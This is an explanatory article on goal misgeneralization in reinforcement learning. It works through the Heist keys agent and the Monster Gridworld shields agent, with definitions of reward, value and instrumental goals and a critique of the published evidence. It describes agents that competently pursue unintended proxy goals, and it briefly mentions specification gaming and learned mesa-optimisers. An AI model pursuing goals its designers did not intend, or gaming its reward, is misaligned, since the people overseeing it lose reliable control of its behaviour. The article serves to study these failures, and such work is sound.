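# Gridworld agents that overvalue keys, shields and other means to a reward

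## Means, ends and goals that generalize wrongly

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour over time to increase the total. Sometimes an agent learns to pursue something that is only a means to a high total, and keeps pursuing it where it no longer helps. For example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that gathers more keys than it has chests to open. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained one agent that keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone and another that cuts down trees faster than they grow back.

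Whether it is right to say that these agents came to want keys, shields or felled trees for their own sake depends on a few terms that have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech. The most important are reward and value.

### A corridor with a key and a chest

The shield and tree experiments take place in gridworlds, and the experiment with keys takes place in a maze that works much like one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for safety research, describes a gridworld as a flat board of square cells, like a chessboard. The agent stands in one cell at a time and can either act on what it finds there or step into one of the four neighbouring cells. Gridworlds are highly abstract, but they keep the learning problem simple and have few confounding factors, which makes it easier to trace odd behaviour to its cause.

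A made-up gridworld, one cell high and five cells long, can illustrate these terms. A key lies at the left end, a chest stands at the right end, and the agent starts in the middle. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto it. Stepping onto the chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, ends when every chest is open. Opening a chest earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0, including picking up the key.

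Reward is the number the environment gives the agent at each step, and the agent is trained to maximize the total. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A good policy for the corridor is to go left without a key and right with one. In the three experiments, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make actions that brought in more reward more likely.

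Most methods also count late rewards for less than early ones, which is called discounting. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the quantity that the agent should maximise as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ is the reward for the step after that, and so on. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. From the middle of the corridor, the agent needs two steps to reach the key and four more to reach the chest, so it gets the reward of 1 on the sixth step. If γ = 0.9, that reward counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

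That figure is also the value of the starting situation. The value of a state is the total future reward, discounted where discounting applies, that the agent can expect from that state onwards. It depends on the policy the agent follows; under the best policy the values in the corridor are these:

| Situation | Steps left to the chest | Reward so far | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle cell, no key | 6 | 0 | 0.59 |
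| Left end, key just picked up | 4 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Middle cell, with key | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Next to the chest, with key | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first and third rows describe the same cell and differ only in the key, which adds 0.31 to the value of standing there, although the agent has received no reward for it. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, call rewards primary and values secondary, since a value is only a prediction of future rewards. They add that an agent should still choose its actions by value, because the states with the highest value bring the most reward in the long run.

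A state's value can be higher or lower than its immediate reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent that moves at random in a five-by-five gridworld, with γ again at 0.9. Any move from one cell earns a reward of 10, any move from another earns 5, and bumping into the edge earns −1. A cell between those two has a value of 4.4, though no move from it earns a reward. The cell with the reward of 10 has a value of only 8.8, because leaving it puts the agent where it is likely to hit the edge.

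A well-trained agent should go after keys even though they give no reward themselves, because it can't open chests without them. An agent heading straight for a key is therefore not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

If the corridor is one cell longer at the left end, with a second key in that cell but still only one chest, fetching the extra key takes two more steps and opens nothing. The return falls from 0.59 to about 0.48. The second key's marginal value, the extra reward that one more key makes possible, is zero. If there is a second chest beside the first, the same key is worth fetching. A key's value therefore depends on how many keys the agent already holds and how many chests are still closed, so a policy has to account for both.

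The effect of a wasted trip on the discounted reward depends on the discount factor, γ. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with γ = 0.999, at which two wasted steps lower the discounted reward by about 0.2 per cent, so discounting by itself gave the agent very little reason to leave a spare key alone.

Suppose that training contains only layouts, which researchers call levels, without spare keys. One possible policy fetches as many keys as there are closed chests and then opens the chests. Another fetches every key in sight before opening the chests. Both earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward doesn't favor either. They behave differently only when the agent meets the longer corridor. This kind of change between the situations met in training and those met later is called a distribution shift.

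### Goals, and what an observer can say about them

The online explainer *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* calls a goal terminal if someone cares about it for itself, as with fun or good food, and instrumental if it matters because it helps to get something else. Humanity makes plastic, for example, because plastic is useful, not out of any deep love of making it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "intrinsic" to mean terminal, and "intrinsification" for the process by which an instrumental goal becomes intrinsic. It considers this process feasible in AI agents because reinforcement learning parallels the way human brains learn from pleasure and pain.

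Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, tie the distinction to the one between reward and value. In their scheme a reward function expresses terminal goals, and an instrumental goal is a state that has high value whatever its own reward. Their example is Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that gets this wrong has conflated reward and value: it treats a state that leads to reward as if the state were itself rewarding. Marklund and colleagues define the mistake exactly. A stand-in reward function r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling it and adding a constant, it equals

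(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the corridor, such a function would pay the agent a little for merely holding a key.

This does not apply directly to the gridworld agents, because Marklund and colleagues study a fault in the reward function given to the agent, and the designers of the gridworlds made no such error. They followed the advice in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that a chess program should be rewarded for winning and never for taking pieces, since it might otherwise find ways to take pieces and lose. The agents got no reward for collecting keys or shields. In the tree experiment, felling trees does earn reward, but the means in question is felling them fast. If any agent conflated reward and value, the conflation arose in what it learned.

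The intended goal is what the designers want and reward, such as opening chests. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour during training, such as "fetch every key, then open chests". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts levels by whether they expose the difference between the two. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one, so training there never discourages the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns less intended reward than it could. The five-cell corridor is non-distinguishing, while the six-cell corridor is distinguishing because following the proxy there reduces the intended reward by 0.11.

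The last term, "behavioural objective", means the goal that an agent appears to optimise, judged from its behaviour alone. It comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, who contrast it with an objective that a network explicitly represents and uses to search among possible actions or plans. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but does not search for ways to do so, because a human designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues concede that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but that knowing this is useless. A behavioural objective is therefore easy to ascribe. Someone who watches an agent fetch every key in a maze can correctly report that it behaves like a key collector and still have no idea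 whether anything in the network represents keys as valuable.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In specification gaming, by contrast, the agent exploits a badly chosen reward. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) write in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a summary for general readers, that when a goal misgeneralizes, the system's capabilities carry over to the new situation but its goal does not. The two failures also differ in how the agent scores on the reward function, since it does well when it games its specification and poorly when its goal misgeneralizes.

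Two different published definitions make this more precise. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward after a distribution shift because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise some other reward. The definition requires both low reward in the new setting and goal-directed behaviour, and they give a formal statistical test for goal-directedness. An agent that gets stuck in a corner doesn't meet the second requirement, because it has stopped working.

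Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using two notions that apply to any learning system, with or without rewards. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the model, without further tuning, as performing that task well. A model is capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance by training it further on a small amount of data, where "quickly" is relative to learning the task from scratch. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new setting, the model be capable of the intended goal but behave in a way that is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. They call their definition of capability provisional, which seems fair, since it doesn't specify how quick the tuning must be.

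The extra requirement changes how some cases are classified. Suppose an agent that has learned to fetch keys and open chests is moved to a maze where the chests have a new colour that its network cannot pick out. It gathers keys efficiently but opens almost no chests. Under the first definition, this could count as goal misgeneralization, because the agent is goal-directed and earns little reward. Under the second, someone would have to train it briefly in the new maze. If it started opening chests long before an untrained network could, then it already had the ability and the goal was at fault. If it needed nearly as much training as an untrained network, Shah and colleagues would call the case a failure of capability.

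Later papers tend to blend the two. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) cites both for one short definition, in which an agent performs competently but pursues unintended goals on unfamiliar inputs.

Both definitions concern what an agent does, and neither requires the network to contain a representation of a goal. Shah and colleagues explicitly reject that requirement, and add that the model need not have a "desire" to pursue anything. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can happen without any learned process of optimisation inside the network, and that their experiments do not demonstrate one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly describe their policies as behaving "as if" in pursuit of the proxy goal.

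### Useful in training, or merely nearby

The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform video game. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of each level during training. When they moved it afterwards, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this result to explain the idea.

The coin just happened to be at the end of the level, though, and reaching the end did not produce it. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same kind of coincidence in a maze where every door is red. An agent that learns to reach red things does as well as one that learns to reach doors, until someone paints the doors blue. Another of their examples is closer to the keys and shields, because the thing pursued causes the reward. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and only the lamp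 earns reward. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, and an agent that ignored the button would get no reward.

Keys, shields and fast felling, like the button, helped to bring in reward during training, so the agents were right to pursue them then. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues list their key experiment under "instrumental goals", separately from CoinRun. The value of one more key, shield or felled tree changed later.

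Did the means become an end for these agents, or did they only keep applying a rule of thumb whose weights suited training but not the conditions they now faced? What experiment could distinguish these two explanations?

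## The agent that gathers more keys than it can use

Matthew Barnett proposed the experiment with keys in 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. A few days earlier, Evan Hubinger had suggested that researchers deliberately build a "mesa-optimiser" to study. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself searches for the actions that best serve some objective, which may differ from the reward it was trained on. Barnett wanted a minimal environment in which such a mismatch would be easy to see.

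Barnett's game has the same basic rules as the corridor with a key and a chest, but it uses a larger grid with walls. The agent can carry any number of keys, and any key opens any chest. If the agent reaches a chest without a key, nothing happens, and the chest doesn't block its way.

Barnett expected the failure to come from the proportion of keys to chests. The training levels would have many chests and few keys, so the agent would nearly always run into a chest on its way to the next key, and "collect as many keys as possible" would work as a simple substitute for the real goal. Barnett suggested limiting the length of training episodes so that the agent almost never ran out of keys to fetch. The test levels would have many keys and few chests. Barnett predicted that the agent would spend all its time on keys in these levels and get no reward, much as people still crave calories now that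 food is plentiful.

Barnett proposed showing that such an agent was competent by putting it in a maze much larger than any it had trained in. If it got around easily and gathered many keys but opened few or no chests, it would clearly still be able to navigate, and the fault would lie in what it pursued. Barnett also wanted to compare it with two hand-coded agents, one built to collect keys and the other to open chests.

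One reader answered that hoarding keys might not be evidence of mesa-optimisation, because a very simple policy could produce the same behaviour. Another thought the outcome would depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. An agent that sees the whole maze can easily learn the best policy, going to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which also does well where keys are plentiful. An agent that sees only the five-by-five patch around it is more likely to learn to pick up every key it finds, because in training it would usually have used one key before finding the next.

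### The experiment in the Heist maze

Koch, Langosco and colleagues built a version of Barnett's game and trained an agent on it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the paper that appeared in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At the time, they called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure".

They adapted Heist, a game from Procgen, a benchmark of arcade-like games with randomly generated levels. In the ordinary game, as described in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), a gem lies behind a series of coloured locks, and keys in matching colours lie around the level. The adapted game has only keys and chests, and, as in Barnett's proposal, only opening a chest earns a reward. The keys the agent holds appear in the top right corner of the screen.

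The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, an average of 2,000 steps per level. Memorising routes would not have helped the agent much with so many layouts, so it had to learn to navigate mazes in general.

The agent was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using a network with two outputs. An "actor" gives the probability of each possible action, and a "critic" estimates the value of the current situation. PPO makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. It also limits the size of each update so that a few lucky episodes can't overturn the whole policy. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's username),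 a forum post about the same experiments, points out that the agent doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose its actions, so in principle it can do things that its own critic rates as poor.

The network had no memory. Many game-playing agents have a recurrent component that carries information from one step to the next, or receive the last few frames of the game together, but this agent acted on a single image at each step. The small pictures of keys in the corner were therefore its only sign that it was holding a key, so to play well it had to respond to them in some way.

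### What the agent did when keys were plentiful

Koch and colleagues report that on the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half the keys. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the inventory display, leaving one or more chests unopened.

Koch and colleagues don't explain why the display attracts the agent, but the design of the network suggests a reason. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of an image, so a key in the corner can set off much the same response as a key in the maze. The agent probably also had little practice with a full display. Keys were scarce and chests were common during training, so it would usually have spent a key soon after finding it. In the test levels the display could fill up,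 and nothing in training had taught the agent that it couldn't reach the keys there.

Barnett correctly predicted that the agent would gather keys it couldn't use, but wrongly expected it to earn nothing, since it also opened chests. The result is also relevant to the reader's doubt about agents that see the whole maze. Heist ordinarily shows the entire level on the screen. If the adapted version did too, the agent had all the information it needed to learn "nearest key, then nearest chest", and it still took the surplus keys.

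Koch and colleagues describe the behaviour using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it will do. They conclude that the agent learned a simple behavioural objective, to "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

The agent must have learned something about chests as well as keys, since keys bring no reward until they open a chest. An agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing in training. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent could have collected every coin in training just by running to the end of each level. Koch and colleagues draw this contrast, noting that their other experiments had a perfect proxy for the reward and the keys-and-chests experiment did not.

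They also write that the agent "more highly values collecting keys than opening chests". They infer this from its movements, so "values" here means something like "prefers" and doesn't refer to the critic's value estimates.

### What one more key is worth

If a level has K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests, meaning whichever of the two numbers is smaller. One more key raises that maximum by

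min(K + 1, C) − min(K, C)

which is 1 if K is less than C and 0 otherwise. In a training level with four keys and eight chests, a fifth key would make a fifth chest possible. In a test level with eight keys and four chests, a ninth key would add nothing, and neither do four of the eight keys that are already there.

The same reasoning works in the middle of an episode. Suppose the agent has picked up p keys so far and has opened j chests. It holds p − j keys, and C − j chests are still closed. Another key is useful only if the agent holds fewer keys than there are closed chests, so only if

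p − j < C − j

The j cancels, leaving p < C. Another key is worth fetching as long as the agent has picked up fewer keys in total than the level had chests at the start.

In training, the number of chests (C) was always twice the number of keys (K). The agent could never pick up more than K keys, so the number it had picked up (p) never came near C, and every key it saw in 200 million steps could still open a chest. Even an agent that carried all its keys for the whole episode would not have come across a surplus key. The agent could therefore learn in training to fetch keys quickly and spend them soon, but not to leave a key alone.

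In the test levels, this pattern held only for the first half of the keys. With eight keys and four chests, each of the first four keys the agent picks up can open a chest. Once it has those four, p equals C and the other four are useless. An agent without memory can't keep track of p, but it can compare the keys in the corner with the closed chests in the maze, provided it can see them all. In training that comparison always had the same result, so the network didn't need to learn it.

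### How much the extra keys cost

Collecting surplus keys takes time, which reduces the agent's total reward only if later rewards are discounted or the episode ends before the agent can collect them. At this experiment's discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour multiplies every later reward by 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.951, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

The effect on the whole episode depends on how many chests are still unopened when the agent makes the detour. In a level with four chests, if the agent opens three before the detour, it loses 5 per cent of the value of one chest, which is a little over 1 per cent of its total. If it makes the detour before opening any, it loses 5 per cent of the total. The agent would have to waste almost 700 steps for delay alone to halve the value of a reward. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that collecting all the keys first brings the agent no benefit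 and would decrease its time-discounted return.

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to earn low reward in the new environment, but it doesn't specify how low. Reward that falls by only 1 to 5 per cent is hard to call low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do set a threshold in the general form of their definition of distinguishing levels. A level qualifies if an agent pursuing the proxy goal can lose more than a chosen amount of intended reward. If that amount is zero, any wasted step makes a level distinguishing. If it is half the reward for a chest, a 50-step detour in a level with four chests isn't enough, because it reduces the reward by at most about a fifth of a chest's worth.

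The case isn't much clearer under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires behaviour inconsistent with the intended goal but doesn't mention low reward. An agent that opens every chest it can is arguably still doing the intended task well, even if it does so a few dozen steps late.

Delay loses the agent reward when the episode ends before it has opened its chests. According to *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, ordinary Heist allows at most 1,000 steps, which leaves time for many detours. The limit can matter much more in other versions of the game. In the version Abdel Sadek and colleagues built in 2025, an episode ends after 128 steps or once the agent has opened min(K, C) chests, so a 50-step detour takes up more than a third of the available time.

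In the episodes where the agent got stuck at the inventory display, however, its reward could be low, because it earns nothing for a chest that stays closed. But the definition also requires the agent to act capably, and it is less clear that it did, since it was trying to reach a picture that it could never pick up. This could equally be described as pursuing keys so persistently that it chased even pictures of them, or as failing to distinguish a key from a picture of one, which is a failure of perception. Getting stuck looks like a mistake about what is on the screen, whereas touring the maze for every last key looks more competent but loses very little reward.

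This makes the experiment a weaker example of goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, but not a weaker example of an agent overvaluing a means. An agent can overvalue keys without losing much, just as someone who buys a drawer full of spare batteries has misjudged how many are useful, even if they waste only a few pounds.

### The numbers behind the description

Koch and colleagues describe the behaviour in words, with a picture of the two kinds of level and some videos. They write that the agent "routinely" collects all the keys first and that the inventory "occasionally" distracts it, but they don't say in what share of episodes either happened, how many surplus keys the agent took, or how many chests it left closed. For CoinRun they did count outcomes, separating episodes in which the agent died or got stuck from those in which it ran past the coin. Such a count can be simple. For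 example, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a language-model agent picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of its runs through a gridworld, and that 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The quantitative evidence for the keys agent is a graph in the appendix of the 2022 version of the paper. It shows the average return during training on levels with many chests and on levels with many keys. According to the caption, the reward in the many-keys test environment is much lower than the training reward.

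That effect is larger than detours alone would suggest. If the graph shows total reward without discounting, as such graphs usually do, delay alone doesn't lower the score. An agent that gathered every key and then opened every chest before time ran out would score as well as a perfect one. A much lower return must therefore come from chests that stayed closed, or from test levels with fewer chests to open.

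Occasional trouble with the inventory doesn't easily explain the gap either. If the agent got stuck in one test episode out of ten and left two of four chests closed each time, the average return would fall by only 5 per cent. Either the agent left chests closed much more often than "occasionally" suggests, or part of the gap has nothing to do with the agent's goal.

Fewer available chests could produce such a gap, because the paper gives the ratio of keys to chests and no absolute numbers. If a training level has four keys and eight chests, at least three kinds of test level would fit the stated ratio:

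| Level | Keys | Chests | Most chests the agent can open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Test, numbers swapped | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Test, same number of keys | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Test, same number of chests | 16 | 8 | 8 |

If the designers swapped the numbers of keys and chests, a perfect agent would earn the same return in training and in the test, so any large drop would be due to the agent's behavior. If they kept the number of keys and reduced the number of chests, a perfect agent's return would fall by half, and a graph of average returns would show a large drop even if the agent made no mistakes. If they kept the number of chests and added keys, a perfect agent's return would double, and the graph would understate the agent's failure.

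Dividing the return in each environment by the most that an agent could earn there would remove the problem. Without the counts, the lower curve is weak evidence that the agent's goal reduced its reward. The evidence that the agent collects surplus keys comes from watching it rather than from the curve, but doesn't show how often this happens.

### Keys instead of chests, or keys before chests

Rohin Shah, later first author on DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization*, described the result more plainly in a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, writing that an agent that trains where keys are rare will collect too many once they are common. In that summary, he does not mention what the agent is trying to achieve. Shah welcomed the experiments but singled out CoinRun as particularly clear.

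Another commenter, Adam Shimi, suggested that the agent's objective might have been to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", rather than what the post described. Shimi asked whether the agent went on to open all the chests in the episodes where it did not get stuck trying to reach its inventory.

The two descriptions are hard to tell apart in training. An agent that takes all four keys and then opens four of the eight chests earns only slightly less than one that alternates between keys and chests, because of the delay. An agent that cares mainly about keys and opens whatever chests it comes across does nearly as well, because chests are everywhere. In the test levels, both kinds of agent would collect the surplus keys, but they should differ once the maze has no keys left. Under Shimi's description, the agent then opens all the chests and finishes with four spare keys and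 nearly full reward. Koch and colleagues describe an agent that visits chests only sometimes, so it may well leave some closed.

An agent that paid attention only to keys might still open some chests along the way. The game opens a chest automatically when an agent with a key walks onto it, and in a maze with narrow corridors, the agent may have no route to the next key that avoids the chests. This could explain a detail that seems to count against Shimi. The agent collected all the keys before opening "the last chest", which implies that it had opened others earlier, whereas an agent that strictly put keys first might be expected to leave them all for the end.

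Both Koch and colleagues' account and Shimi's can explain why the agent kept trying to get the keys shown in its inventory while chests stood closed. On Shimi's description, the agent must finish collecting keys before it turns to the chests. If the network mistakes the pictures in the corner for real keys, there will always seem to be another key to collect, and the agent will never get to the chests. So Shimi was right to set those episodes aside and ask about the rest.

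The difference affects how serious the failure is. If Shimi is right, the agent still uses its keys to open chests, and its fault is that it doesn't know when it has enough keys. If it neglects the chests even after it has every key, then it has to some degree come to pursue keys instead of chests. Counting the chests it opened after taking the last key from the maze would help to decide between the two. Koch and colleagues give no such count, and no other comment under the post answers Shimi's question.

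## The agent that collects shields after the monsters are gone

Koch and colleagues needed a second set of levels to show that their agent took too many keys. Shah and colleagues trained and tested their shield-collecting agent in a single game, Monster Gridworld. They trained it on short episodes, then let it play for eight times as long. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster while there were still shields on the board, which were no longer useful. It had rarely met this situation in training.

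### The rules, and what a shield is worth

The board is 14 by 14 cells. At the start it holds the agent, five monsters, five shields and five apples. Picking up an apple earns a reward of 1, and picking up a shield earns nothing. The monsters chase the agent. If a monster catches the agent when it has no shield, the agent loses 1 and the monster stays on the board. If the agent has a shield, it loses nothing, and both the monster and the shield disappear. The agent can hold up to ten shields. According to *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post that discusses the experiment, apples and shields appear and disappear during an episode, while the number of monsters is set at the start.

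On each turn, any remaining monsters have a 20 per cent chance of moving twice, so they are slightly faster than the agent and it can't keep running from them. In part of an episode that Shah and colleagues print, an agent without shields lost 1 point on step 10, 1 on step 11 and 2 on step 12, when the monsters moved twice. The total loss of 4 points equals the reward for four apples. The agent picked up a shield at the end of step 12, used it to destroy a monster on step 13, and picked up another on step 14.

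A monster that has disappeared can't attack again, so an early shield prevents all later collisions with that monster. This makes shields very valuable at the start of an episode, although they bring no reward themselves.

As with the keys, the value of another shield depends on how many the agent has already picked up in total. Each shield destroys one monster, so any shield after the fifth is useless, though the agent can carry up to ten.

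Shah and colleagues describe the best policy more loosely, as focusing on shields while monsters are present and on apples when there are none. Strictly, an agent with five shields and five monsters chasing it could ignore a sixth shield. In practice the two policies probably differ little, since fast monsters will use up most shields soon after the agent finds them.

Once the last monster is gone, neither policy collects shields, and the agent can see when this happens. It receives the whole board as four 14 by 14 layers, apparently one each for the agent, the monsters, the shields and the apples. Each layer has a 1 where something stands and a 0 everywhere else, so the monster layer is all zeros when no monsters remain. The agent also receives a count of the shields it holds, so it can't mistake its inventory for objects on the board, as the keys agent sometimes did.

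Collecting surplus shields also makes the agent lose more reward than collecting surplus keys did. A detour for a useless key mostly delays opening the chests, but in Monster Gridworld there are always more apples to fetch, and the episode ends after a fixed number of steps. If each pickup takes about six steps, the agent can make about 29 pickups in 175 steps without monsters, and each shield it collects means one fewer apple.

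### Training on 25, 100 or 200 steps

Shah and colleagues trained three kinds of agent that differed only in the length of their training episodes, which was 25, 100 or 200 steps. They trained ten networks for each length, using different random seeds. Each network trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off. That is at least 120 million episodes of 25 steps, or 15 million of 200 steps. The 25-step agents therefore had plenty of training, so any fault in them comes from what that training contained.

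Shah and colleagues then discarded the best and the worst of the ten networks for each length and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes of 200 steps, giving 800 test episodes for each kind of agent. For comparison, they ran an agent that moved at random.

Discarding two networks in ten makes the averages steadier, but luck in training can change what an agent pursues. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents trained by the same procedure but with different random seeds sometimes developed different preferences, and a few behaved very unlike the rest in unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues discarded their two networks before the long test, so they presumably ranked them on something else, such as their training scores. If so, the remaining eight could still include an agent with extreme habits in long episodes, and the published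 averages wouldn't reveal it.

### What the agents did with the extra time

Shah and colleagues present the results as a graph that follows the agents over the 200 steps of an episode. They compare its curves in words but don't give totals. For about the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present and all the trained agents concentrate on shields. After that, the agents have often destroyed all five monsters, and their behavior begins to differ.

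| Agent | Fewest episodes in training | Behaviour once the monsters are gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25-step | 120 million | Keeps collecting many shields and gets fewer apples than the 200-step agent |
| 100-step | 30 million | Collects apples, and picks up shields about as often as a random agent |
| 200-step | 15 million | Almost the same as the 100-step agent |

The curves for the 100-step and 200-step agents mostly overlap. On a web page with videos of the agents, Shah and colleagues write that the 100-step agent "switches almost exclusively to collecting apples", while the 25-step agent "doesn't switch completely". They label these videos as cherry-picked and also link to randomly chosen ones, which is good practice because one striking episode is weak evidence.

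The random agent provides a useful baseline, which the keys experiment lacked. An agent that ignores shields will still walk over some. With five shields on 196 cells, an agent that entered a new cell at every step would collect one about every 39 steps, or four or five in 175 steps. An agent that heads straight from apple to apple visits more new cells than one that wanders back and forth, so if it ignores shields it should still collect at least as many as the random agent. The 100-step and 200-step agents collected about as many as the random agent, so they showed no sign of seeking shields out.

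The monsters also affect how to interpret the other two curves. Extra shields are surplus only once all five monsters are gone, and the agents destroyed all five "often" but not always. In episodes where one survived, another shield could still be useful.

Shah and colleagues describe the possible goals as a spectrum, from preferring shields only while monsters are present, as intended, to always preferring them. They place the 25-step agent in the middle because it took more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agent, but fewer shields and more apples than it would have if it always preferred shields.

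Training gave the 25-step agent some incentive to learn the intended goal. Shah and colleagues point out that it had the information to tell the goals apart, since it got reward for apples and never for shields. The keys agent had never encountered a surplus key, but the shield agent must have encountered a few boards without monsters, as "almost always" leaves room for exceptions. It would have learned slowly from them, though. Suppose that one training episode in twenty ended with three monster-free steps. An agent that wasted all three on a shield would usually lose one apple or none, an average of at most 0.05 points per episode, while a single bad turn among the monsters loses 2 points.

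Shah and colleagues require that an example of goal misgeneralization behave "badly" in the new setting, but they don't define what counts as bad. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparing an agent with the best possible one can't distinguish a harmful result from one that is merely less good than it could be. They propose also comparing the agent with a "baseline value", the result if nobody deploys an agent. In Monster Gridworld that baseline is 0, because without an agent nobody collects apples or gets hit. The 25-step agent went on collecting apples after it had removed the monsters, so over a full episode it very likely ended above 0, which would make it helpful by this measure even though it wasted much of its time.

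### Fitting a goal to behaviour in the middle

In their table of examples, Shah and colleagues name the 25-step agent's wrong goal as "collect apples and shields". An agent at the far end of their spectrum would always prefer shields, so it would leave an apple in the next cell to fetch a shield from across the board. An agent that collects both would take the apple first. The broader name suits the 25-step agent better, since it kept eating apples.

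Shah and colleagues also require that there be some non-trivial task on which the agent scores close to the best possible. For this agent the task would be collecting apples and shields, but they don't report its score on that task, and they don't say whether a shield counts for as much as an apple. One way to write the goal down is to give the agent a score of

A + wS

where A is the number of apples, S is the number of shields and w is the weight of a shield. With w = 0 the agent cares only about apples, which is right once the monsters are gone. With a very large w it cares almost only about shields. Somewhere between the two there is probably a weight that reproduces whatever mixture the agent collected.

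A weight chosen to match the mixture will match it even if the mixture arose in another way, and at least three other ways are possible here.

The average may combine two kinds of agent. If four of the eight networks switched fully to apples and the other four never switched, the average would be in the middle even though no network had an intermediate goal.

The limit on shields could have a similar effect. When the monsters are gone, the agent no longer uses up shields, so it can gain at most ten more. Shah and colleagues don't say what happens when an agent with ten shields steps onto another one. If the agent can't pick it up, even one that always preferred shields would soon reach the limit, and it might well turn to apples.

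The agent's memory could also cause some of its odd behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe the network as the one they used for the video game CoinRun with a simpler part for reading the image, so it apparently kept CoinRun's LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. The keys agent had no such memory. In an agent trained on 25-step episodes, the LSTM never ran past step 25 during training, so by step 60 of a test episode its contents are unfamiliar, as is the empty monster layer. Starting a new episode on a board without monsters would show how the agent behaves when only the monster layer is unfamiliar.

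A fitted goal explains more if it predicts choices outside the data used to fit it. Suppose w = 0.5, an apple is six steps away, and a shield is four steps away in the other direction. The apple is worth 1/6 of a point per step, about 0.17, and the shield 0.5/4, about 0.13, so the agent should go for the apple. If the shield is two steps away, it is worth 0.25 per step, and the agent should go for the shield first. An agent that switched targets at the predicted distances on many boards would be behaving as though a shield were worth half an apple.

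Brown and Young ran a test of this sort on other agents. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They used some of the pairs to work out a single score for each object, then used the scores to predict the agent's more frequent choice in pairs they had held back. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of those pairs. The training hadn't required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so the result could easily have been different. Shah and colleagues report no such prediction for the shield agent.

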